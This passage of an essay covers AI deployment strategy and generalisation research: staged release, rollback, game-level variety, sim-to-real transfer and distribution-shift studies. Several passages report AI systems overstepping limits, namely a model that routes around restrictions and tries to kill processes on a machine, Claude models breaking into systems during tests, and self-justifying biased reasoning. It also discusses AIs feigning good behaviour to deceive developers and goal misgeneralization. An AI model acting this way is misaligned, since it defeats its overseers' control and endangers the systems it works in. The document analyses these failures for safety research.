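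Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more pessimistic version of this argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous, because a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects many problems to appear only in powerful ones, including an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers.

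*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that the term "first critical try" covers many things nobody worries about. Your first sip from a new bottle of water is one, since you would not get a second try if the water were poisoned, but you drink it because poison is very unlikely. Having only one try matters when failure is reasonably likely and you cannot learn enough from safer trials to prevent it.

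That essay also discusses whether there has to be a critical try at all. If power stays widely distributed, perhaps no single AI will ever be able to take over, but several might still cause a disaster by misbehaving separately. If two AIs misbehaved six months apart, people could deal with the first before the second began, but a few days might be too short. Copies of one model are more likely to fail close together, much as the refund agent's errors were correlated.

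In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky replied to people who expect to learn enough from safe systems. Lending someone ten dollars does not tell you whether to trust them with a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. Another example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. NASA had learned from earlier probes, run tests on the ground and understood the physics very well, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel and oxidiser vapour that leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity, which tests on Earth had not reproduced.

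A commenter on that essay objected that the real disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from safe systems carries over to dangerous ones, and that the analogies don't settle this. The objection seems right, because we can't tell from the Mars Observer's failure or the Moon landing's success which of the two an advanced AI would resemble.

### The case for early release

OpenAI has a policy of learning from real use, which it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, says the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice, and it made sense to be very cautious with weak systems. OpenAI at first held back its early language model GPT-2 for this reason. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and believes that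 the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Releasing systems gradually also gives society time to adapt.

OpenAI says it may make exceptions to this policy by limiting a riskier model to trusted users or a constrained environment, or by releasing only the tools that the model has developed. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, still objected that the policy favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If failures appear mainly in use, such evidence will seldom exist before a release.

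OpenAI's July 2026 account is good evidence for the policy. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Existing tests had not detected the behaviour. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole task as it unfolds and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

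This is OpenAI's description of its own model, and the company might have found some of these failures without a release. Its tests suited models that worked for shorter periods, and the GitHub episode happened during an evaluation. But its researchers built the longer tests only after seeing what went wrong. Real use can supply situations that nobody thought to test and that improving the existing tests would not add.

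The release was also limited to staff, and the company was watching and could withdraw the model at any time. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* similarly proposes making it a top priority to build and test safeguards that can correct a misaligned model after training or even after deployment. Neither example supports releasing a barely tested system to the public.

Some people think small steps also answer Yudkowsky's argument. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that safety methods need only carry over from each model to its successor, not from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4 in one jump. A commenter replied that this might not hold for systems that are increasingly able to work against their developers. Small steps help only if people find and fix the problems at each step before taking the next.

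### How much harm a fault does before someone fixes it

A simple formula helps to compare the two positions:

expected harm = failure rate × exposure × time to detection × harm per failure.

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent overpay by £5 in one of every 100,000 conversations. The shop begins with 100,000 conversations a day and takes 30 days to find and fix the fault. The expected harm is 1/100,000 × 100,000 × 30 × £5 = £150. At 10 million conversations a day, the expected harm over the same 30 days would be £15,000.

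But a larger release would shorten the time to detection. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance that the fault occurs at least once, which the first stage provides in three days. If the shop notices only 5% of failures, it needs 20 times as many conversations for the same chance of noticing the fault, which takes 60 days.

Suppose the shop notices a share d of failures and then takes L days to investigate and withdraw the agent. On average, 1/d failures will occur up to and including the first one it notices, however large the release. If f is the failure rate and E is the number of conversations a day, another f × E × L will occur during the delay. The expected number of failures is therefore

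1/d + f × E × L.

The table assumes that the shop notices 5% of failures and takes ten days to act.

| Conversations a day | Time for a 95% chance of noticing the fault | Expected failures before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,000 days | 20.1 |
| 100,000 | 60 days | 30 |
| 10,000,000 | 14 hours | 1,020 |

Starting with 100,000 conversations a day instead of 10 million prevents nearly 1,000 failures. Starting with 1,000 a day prevents only about ten more, and the shop might wait 16 years to notice the fault. Better monitoring would help far more. If the shop noticed half of all failures, the wait in the middle row would fall from 60 days to six, and the expected failures would fall from 30 to 12.

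Thirty overpayments of £5 each cost £150, a cheap way to find a fault that the scripted tickets missed. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky objects to learning from mistakes like these, which people can survive and correct.

The calculation changes if one failure does all the damage. Suppose the fault exposes the whole customer database at a cost of £5 million. Noticing it quickly might prevent a second exposure, but it cannot undo the first. A first stage without an exposure would not be very reassuring either, because after two weeks and 1.4 million conversations, the rate could still be as high as one in 467,000. The expected loss would then be more than £10 per conversation, which is probably more than the agent saves.

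Even this loss is not irreversible for everyone. The customers can't make their data secret again, but the shop may survive, and other shops can learn from its mistake. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction about the Mars Observer, which was a single try for the people who had staked their careers on it but not for humanity. A failure is useful as a lesson only if someone is left to apply it.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays constant as exposure grows. People who want undeserved refunds will raise that rate once they learn which wording works. An AI that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave would have a failure rate of zero in the early stages, then misbehave once it had enough power to succeed. Iterative deployment works when early failures resemble later ones, so Carlsmith's argument matters most when they don't.

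### Staged release, shadow running and rollback

In a staged release, developers give a system to a small share of users or places and widen access only if the results are acceptable. Robotaxi companies, for example, have expanded city by city. The shop should decide in advance how long each stage will last and which results would stop the expansion. With 100,000 conversations a day and 5% of failures noticed, a two-week stage has only about a 50% chance of revealing the fault in the example.

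Each stage is also a sample with its own peculiarities. If the first users are staff or enthusiastic volunteers, the shop will learn little about how the agent handles angry customers or fraudsters. It could instead choose customers at random and reduce the harm from each failure by limiting what the agent can do, starting with refunds of up to £20 and raising the limit later.

Shadow running avoids most of the harm by running the new system on live inputs without using its outputs. The refund agent would read each message and record a decision, while the existing staff or system handled the customer. The shop could then compare the agent's decisions with the actual ones. This tests the agent on real wording and a real mix of claims before any customer depends on it.

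When the new agent and the existing system disagree, someone still has to decide which answer was right. If they disagreed on 2% of 100,000 messages a day, staff would have to read 2,000 cases to find a fault that occurred about once. Shadow running becomes less realistic as a conversation continues, because the customer's second message is a reply to the existing system. It also cannot show how customers would adapt to the new agent's decisions, or what would happen if the payment service timed out halfway through one of the agent's refunds.

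Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one fails, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. It can shorten the delay L from days to minutes if the developers have kept the old version ready and it still suits current conditions. It does not recover money or data already lost.

A fault can also damage the means of repair. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, a lander designed to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982 an update meant to help its ageing battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. An AI agent could do something similar if it controlled its own monitoring. In one of the incidents that OpenAI's new safeguards missed, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and failed only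 because the command timed out. Developers should keep rollback controls where the agent cannot change them.

### An AI that prescribes acne treatments

A medical release could combine several of these precautions. Suppose a regulator allows an AI to prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

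The first stage resembles shadow running, because no prescription takes effect until a physician agrees with it. If the physician found no errors in 100 cases, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 3% by the rule of three. After 500 cases without an error, the limit would be 0.6%, or one patient in 167. One error in the 500 would raise the limit to about 0.95%.

Rarer faults could easily go unnoticed. One that affected one patient in 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 patients and a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500. If the weekly sample then covered one prescription in ten, a physician would review an affected case only after about 10,000 more patients, on average. The physician would also have to recognise the error, and some problems, such as a bad skin reaction, may not be visible in the prescription.

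For mild skin treatments this may be a reasonable risk, since the short list limits the harm one mistake can do. The same 500 cases would be much weaker support for letting an AI prescribe blood thinners, because one error could be fatal and the cases involved a different kind of patient and a different decision.

### Testing rules in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to test them before putting them on the market, using metrics and thresholds set in advance to suit the system's purpose. Many of these providers may also run trials in real-world conditions before release, under a plan that a national authority has approved. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. A trial can last six months and can be extended once for six more. The provider must be able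 to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, and must suspend the trial after a serious incident if it cannot quickly reduce the danger.

The EU requirement to test high-risk AI systems before release does not apply yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a new regulation has moved the main deadline for these systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing what providers must do to manage risks. High-risk systems that form part of products already subject to EU safety law have until August 2028.

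The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, the shop's customers have had a right to know that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but the shop does not have to tell them that they are among the agent's first users.

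## Experiments that vary the number of training contexts

Staged release limits the harm from faults that developers have not found. Training a system in more varied contexts might reduce the number of faults. To check this, researchers train several copies of a system on different numbers of contexts, keep the rest of the training as similar as they can, and test each copy in situations that were not in its training.

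Much of the early work used video games, because a program can generate as many levels as researchers want. Researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to the reward.

### How many game levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple game called CoinRun. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only reward.

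The researchers trained nine agents. Eight had a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a new level almost every time, about two million in all. Every agent played for 256 million time steps, so those with fewer levels simply played each one more often. The team repeated the whole experiment five times. With the better of two neural networks, the average results included these:

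| Levels in training | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

An agent trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. More practice on the same few levels did little to prepare it for others. Agents needed even more variety to solve new mazes. After training on 16,000 mazes, they still failed about one new maze in eight, and they did as well on new mazes as on old ones only after training on around 128,000.

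*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to 16 games, known together as Procgen. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they played new levels as well as the ones they had trained on. In a separate experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order and went back to the start when they failed. They became good at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

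The number of training levels needed varied with the game and the neural network, so neither 10,000 nor 128,000 is a target for other systems. The new levels were also an easy test in one respect, because the same program generated them and the training levels. They didn't present a different kind of situation. For example, the coin was at the far right in every CoinRun level, both in training and in testing.

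### The agent that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a coin at the end of each level, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from capability failures, such as getting stuck or dying. They argue that it could be more dangerous because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent causes.

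The agents' goal might have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, so the team made that wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Varying the layouts and obstacles of the training levels did not help because the coin's position never changed. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

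Small changes to the training contexts were not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and these agents went to the corner even after the cheese had moved. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training. Agents kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the agents later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, they picked the gem 89% of the time. This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

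In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three small maze games. They varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and the accidental one called for different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary random sampling, agents needed a share of about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third to learn the intended goal.

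The paper also proves that a small share may not be enough. Suppose scores in each level run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals require different behavior. An agent that pursues the accidental goal perfectly gets the best possible score in all the other levels, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops short of the best possible average, say within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, the training may produce this agent. In CoinRun, even the best agents failed about 2% of their training levels, so a wrong goal that made them fail another 0.1% would be hard to notice in the score.

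Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's actual score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so the method picks more of those levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of the method succeeded when 1% of the available levels were informative.

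The method still depends on the level generator. When the generator produced no informative levels, the method worked only if it could edit existing levels to create some. The method also needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, one version with a poor estimate did worse than random sampling.

### Why variety works only on what varies

An accidental cue is a feature that occurs with the right answer in training but has no real connection to it. If the two always occur together, a system that relies on the cue gets the same reward as one that has learned the intended rule. Varying the training contexts helps by creating cases where relying on the cue leads to mistakes.

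A rough calculation shows how powerful this can be. Suppose the refund agent trains in N simulated shops, and a million accidental cues could each take the place of the real rule. In any one shop, each cue has a 50% chance of fitting the right decisions by coincidence. The expected number of cues that fit every shop is then

1,000,000 / 2ᴺ.

That is about 977 after 10 shops, about one after 20, and about 0.001 after 30. The developers do not need to know what any of these cues are. Each additional shop eliminates fewer cues than the one before it.

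But adding more shops does not weaken a cue that is the same in all of them. If fraudsters were the only curt customers in every shop's scripts, curtness would still predict fraud across 10,000 shops. Adding a few hundred curt but honest customers to one shop would do more to fix the problem.

Developers often crop training images, flip them or change their colours. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as "feature removal", because a model learns to rely less on whatever the developers alter. It improves results in new places if the altered features are the misleading ones, which depends partly on luck. It can also remove useful features, such as colour for a model that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

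### From simulation to a real robot

Real robots are slow and can break, so researchers often train them in simulation. But no simulation matches the real world exactly. One solution is domain randomization, which means varying the simulation so widely that the real world looks to the system like another variation.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network in simulation to locate objects on a table. They gave the objects random colours, gradients and checks, and varied the lights, the camera and the number of distracting objects, without trying to make the scenes realistic. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. The network was still accurate enough for a robot to pick objects out of clutter.

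Some kinds of variety made little or no difference. Tobin and colleagues found that adding random noise to the images had little effect. In a similar task, *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) found that varying the lighting did not reduce the error on real images.

Choosing what to vary, and by how much, took a lot of manual work. OpenAI automated part of it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). The procedure, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

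1. The researchers list the quantities that the simulator can vary, such as friction and gravity. Each starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. A program picks one quantity at random and sets it to the lowest or highest value in its current range. It draws the other quantities at random from their own ranges.
3. The simulated hand attempts its task under these conditions, and the program records how well it does.
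4. Once the program has enough results for that end of the range, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves that end outward by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the end inward.
5. The program clears those results and repeats the process from step 2. In between, the hand trains on simulations drawn from the current ranges.

The conditions therefore become more varied only as the hand improves. OpenAI tested the procedure on a simpler task than the Rubik's cube, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. Each version had ten attempts on the real hand, and the table gives the average number of targets it reached.

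| Variety in training | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, very large | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, largest | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the version trained on ranges chosen by people and the one trained on "large" automatic ranges, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. Their scores in simulation were close, but the version with more variety did about five times as well on the real hand. The last two versions also trained longer and with more computing power, so variety alone may not explain their results.

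Results for the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images show even more clearly that simulated tests can mislead. When trained without randomization, the network had an average orientation error of 4.0° in simulation and 128.8° on real images. When trained with randomization, its errors were 6.5° and 7.8°. Choosing between the two versions by their simulated error would have favored the one that had the far larger error on real images.

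Variety may also help an agent with a memory learn about a changing feature during use, instead of having to ignore it. The network that controlled the hand had a memory, and OpenAI hypothesised that training it on more conditions than it could memorise would lead it to work out the current conditions as it went along. In simulated trials, the network went through a clear adjustment period over the first few turns of the cube, which fits this explanation.

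The real hand had modest success with the Rubik's cube. With sensors inside the cube, the best version completed half of a scramble in six attempts out of ten and a full scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube, in two. With cameras alone, it never completed a full scramble.

Even a successful transfer to the real world may not last. An earlier OpenAI system averaged 18.8 block positions on the real hand. When the team tried it again, it averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since changed the hardware.

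### More environments for language model agents

For a language model agent, an environment is a set of tools, data and rules in which it carries out tasks, such as a mock airline booking system. Developers can write more tasks for one environment or build more environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that extra tasks cannot replace extra environments. Training on one environment improves the agent's average reward there, but developers care about its average reward across all the environments where it might be used, and their tools and rules may differ.

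*RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on collections of environments, which are programs that generate problems and check the answers. It varied the number of environments in each collection and tested the models on 50 environments kept out of training. All four models consistently did better when trained on larger collections. A shortage of data doesn't explain the difference, because a single environment could already generate unlimited problems. The result is similar to CoinRun's, though the held-out environments were more distinct than new levels of one game.

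*Agent-World* (2026) tested a wider range, from no training environments to nearly 2,000, and evaluated agents on four sets of tool-using tasks. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Web search scores rose from 7.0% to 47.0%, but database scores rose only from 4.8% to 19.9%. Scores rose more slowly after 500 environments.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, on a much smaller scale. Going from 50 to 75 environments improved results on unseen tasks more than going from 75 to 85 did. The paper suggests that later environments may overlap with earlier ones. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so a smaller gain from the second would be unsurprising even if every environment were equally useful.

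Which environments developers add can matter as much as how many. In *EnvHarness* (2026), researchers gave an agent written lessons drawn from up to 300 programming environments, without retraining the underlying model. The agent scored 52.13 on a standard programming test with lessons from ordinary benchmark environments and 50.37 with lessons from automatically generated ones. It scored higher still with lessons from environments aimed at its current weaknesses. The regret method similarly looks for situations that the agent handles badly.

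Training in one environment is sometimes enough for a skill to transfer to others. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), language models learned to answer questions by searching a single fictional world. They did about as well in newly generated worlds, including one ten times larger. None of the facts carried over, but the new worlds required the same search skill. A refund agent trained on one product catalogue might similarly cope with a new one, but this result gives no reason to expect it to cope with a new payment system.

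These studies measure whether agents complete their tasks, but not whether an agent stays within its limits when a task is impossible, or whether it has learned a goal that only resembles the intended one.

### Two versions of Claude Mythos 5

In 2026, after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic made a comparison that comes closer to those questions. It compared two versions of Claude Mythos 5 that continued from the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through reinforcement learning. One version trained with more "alignment environments", which teach a model to respect boundaries. For example, developers might add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, then reward the model only if it accepts failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic released the version that trained with fewer of these environments.

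The company later tested both for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. In one example, a model argued that publishing a package to a public registry was not really an attack on the registry. A second model graded how severe the bias was from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the version with more alignment environments 2.8, and the released version 4.1.

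The released version therefore improved by 1.1 points without the extra environments. The other version improved by 2.4 points, so the environments can account for about 1.3 points of its gain. Even this figure is uncertain, for several reasons.

The evaluation had only 12 scenarios. If results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, no number of reruns could provide more information than 60 independent trials. The scenarios also covered a narrow range of situations, such as attacking computers outside the permitted network, so they provide little evidence about other areas, such as medical advice. Anthropic built the scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and its other released models, and this may have exaggerated the released version's score relative to its sibling's.

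Each version was also trained only once, and two runs with identical environments might have differed somewhat. The versions differed in more than their environments, because the released version's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that learns to ask fewer questions might also become less willing to stop when it is unsure.

The comparison is still useful because it involves a leading model and a kind of behaviour that matters for safety. It supports including situations in which the right response is to stop. It is weaker evidence about how many different environments a model needs, because Anthropic compared only two sets. It is more like the experiment that moved the coin in 2% of levels than the one that increased the number of levels from 100 to 16,000.

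### What variety costs

Anthropic left the environments out of the released version partly because it had weak evidence that they made the model lazier. Employees also found the released version much more usable. That version did only slightly worse on the company's alignment tests at the time, and the difference was within the variation seen between earlier training runs. Anthropic now considers the decision a mistake and does not think the environments were particularly responsible for the laziness.

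Training on varied contexts can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's robot hand accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience with the Rubik's cube, over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. When OpenAI fixed the ranges of variation from the start instead of expanding them gradually, wider ranges took longer to learn, and the researchers suspected that sufficiently wide ones would make a hard task impossible to learn from scratch.

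Training on more contexts may also make a system worse in familiar situations. The weaker of the two CoinRun networks solved 99.5% of its training levels when it had 100 of them, but only 90.9% when it had an unlimited number. A shop whose customers are all alike might reasonably prefer a system trained on fewer contexts. The trade-off is not inevitable, since the stronger network lost little, and in many Procgen games agents did better even on their training levels once the set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that these agents improved because a larger set includes levels that teach skills useful in the others.

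Variety also creates a risk if it improves an agent's skills without correcting its goal. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a condition for goal misgeneralization, since an agent without robust skills would fail in a new situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that techniques that improve only capability could make the outcome worse. Developers therefore need to vary the situations in which good and bad goals lead to different behavior, as well as those that make the task harder.

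### Getting more from the same contexts

Data from new contexts can be expensive to collect, so researchers have developed many training methods meant to make better use of a few contexts. One of them, invariant risk minimization, aims to learn features for which the same classifier is best in every training context. The simplest alternative is to pool all the data and train as usual.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training in a system called DomainBed. They used seven sets of images, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 neural networks for the full comparison.

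Ordinary training averaged 67.0% on the hidden domains, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, even with two other ways of choosing each method's settings.

Every method had the same domains to learn from, so this result is not evidence against variety itself. It suggests that a clever method is a poor substitute for more contexts. Several of the image sets had only four domains, which left three for training. In the calculation with a million accidental cues, 125,000 would remain after three contexts.

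The specialised methods did better when the researchers chose settings using examples from the hidden domain. On a set of coloured digits, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2% with invariant risk minimization and from 52.0% to 58.5% with ordinary training. Such a method might be worthwhile if developers know what change to expect and have examples of it, though they often have neither before a first deployment.

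Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that every method assumes something stays the same between domains, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. They also question whether some of the image sets are realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could collect cartoons. They suggest studying medical images from different hospitals and self-driving cars in different cities instead.

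## Studies that move a finished system to new places and users

Another kind of study tests a finished system, unchanged, in a new setting. Researchers test a model in the setting its developers used, test it again with another hospital's patients, a different camera or members of the public, and compare the scores. The gap shows how inaccurate the developers' own test would have been as a guide to performance in the new setting.

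### A second test for image classifiers

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new 10,000-image test, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time, and hired workers on the same online marketplace to check the labels.

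Existing models scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the old one. The model that had scored highest on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance could not explain this, because a sample of 10,000 images should give an accuracy within about one point of the true value. Another possibility was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test and had learned its quirks. But in that case the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than the older ones. Across all the models, the results fitted a simple formula:

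new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored one point higher than another on the old test scored about 1.11 points higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they made a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models recovered almost all of their original accuracy. Small choices about which images to keep had changed the scores by more than ten points.

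The models' ranking hardly changed, though. A company choosing between two classifiers could have relied on the old test to pick the better one, but its estimate of that classifier's accuracy would have been far too high.

### When better scores carry over

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same regularity elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on new data. After they stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the line.

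These results favour ordinary benchmarks, because a model's score on familiar data had a close linear relationship with its score on new data. A developer who improved the first could expect to improve the second. The two scores were rarely equal, however, so somebody had to test several models in the new setting to learn how large the drop would be. The mathematical limit on error in a new domain does not guarantee such a close relationship, since it allows models with equal test scores to perform very differently there.

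The pattern was looser for photographs from new wildlife cameras, where the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among the others.

In tests on slides of breast cancer tissue, a model's accuracy at the hospitals that supplied its training data did not reliably predict its accuracy at a new hospital. The models had to decide whether a patch of tissue contained a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

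The slides are one of ten datasets in a collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, which covers changes that occur in real use. Four of the results were:

| Task | New setting | Comparison score | Score in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Detecting heads of wheat | Another continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identifying an altered gene from images of cells | Other laboratory batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
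| Completing method and class names in code | Other software projects | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to detect, so a detector might do worse in North America than in Europe even if it had trained on North American images. To account for such differences in the wheat and cell tests, Koh and colleagues trained a second model for each, partly on data from the new setting, and tested it there too. It did better than the original, so harder images alone could not explain the drop. Koh and colleagues did not use this check for the slides or the code.

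These figures do not show how large a typical drop is, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several real changes that did little harm to performance, such as a change of place when recognising objects on the road, or a change of user when judging whether Yelp reviews were favourable.

### Models that differ only by chance

Results on the tissue slides may have varied so widely because the training data didn't determine which features a model should rely on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. Some of those models may rely on the shape of a tumour and others on the colour of the stain. If both kinds work in the familiar hospitals, the test can't distinguish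 them, and training may produce either.

To check for this, the researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the network's starting values. The copies scored almost the same on ImageNet, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' ordinary scores were of little use in predicting which ones would do best on the altered images. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies still varied more on them than on the ordinary test.

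The team did the same with ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar types of camera, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition model is weaker. The researchers tested whether the copies varied more on particular skin types than chance would explain, and found a sign of this for one of four types (p = 0.03). If there were no real effect, four such tests would still produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. The researchers describe the result as exploratory.

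Underspecification is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found. Those lines cover models whose ordinary scores often differ by many points, while the 50 copies differed by fractions of a point. An ordinary test can separate a good model from a bad one and still be useless for choosing among several good ones. If the refund shop trained its agent ten times and every version scored about 95%, it would have no reason to expect the version with 95.4% to serve customers better than the one with 95.0%.

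### Averages that conceal a reversal

The straight lines may also look better than they should because each point averages many kinds of case. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used collections of new data for groups of examples that did not follow the trend. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the new data, in which models that scored higher on familiar data did worse. In an example from the MIT EECS article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, models that diagnosed chest X-rays better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity or with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

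A search through thousands of examples will always turn up some exceptions, so finding them proves little by itself. The X-ray example is more convincing because the patients have something medically recognisable in common. A hospital that treats many people with pleural conditions could choose the model with the best overall score and get the one that works worse for its patients.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed how the trend can reverse. When some training examples have the wrong label, a flexible model can fit them by using irrelevant details of each example. That may do little damage on familiar data, but in a new setting those details change and the model's answers change with them. The researchers proved conditions under which a simple linear classifier must have a large error in the new setting. Developers who know their labels are unreliable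 therefore have less reason to trust that a better test score will carry over.

### Finding the way in a mine

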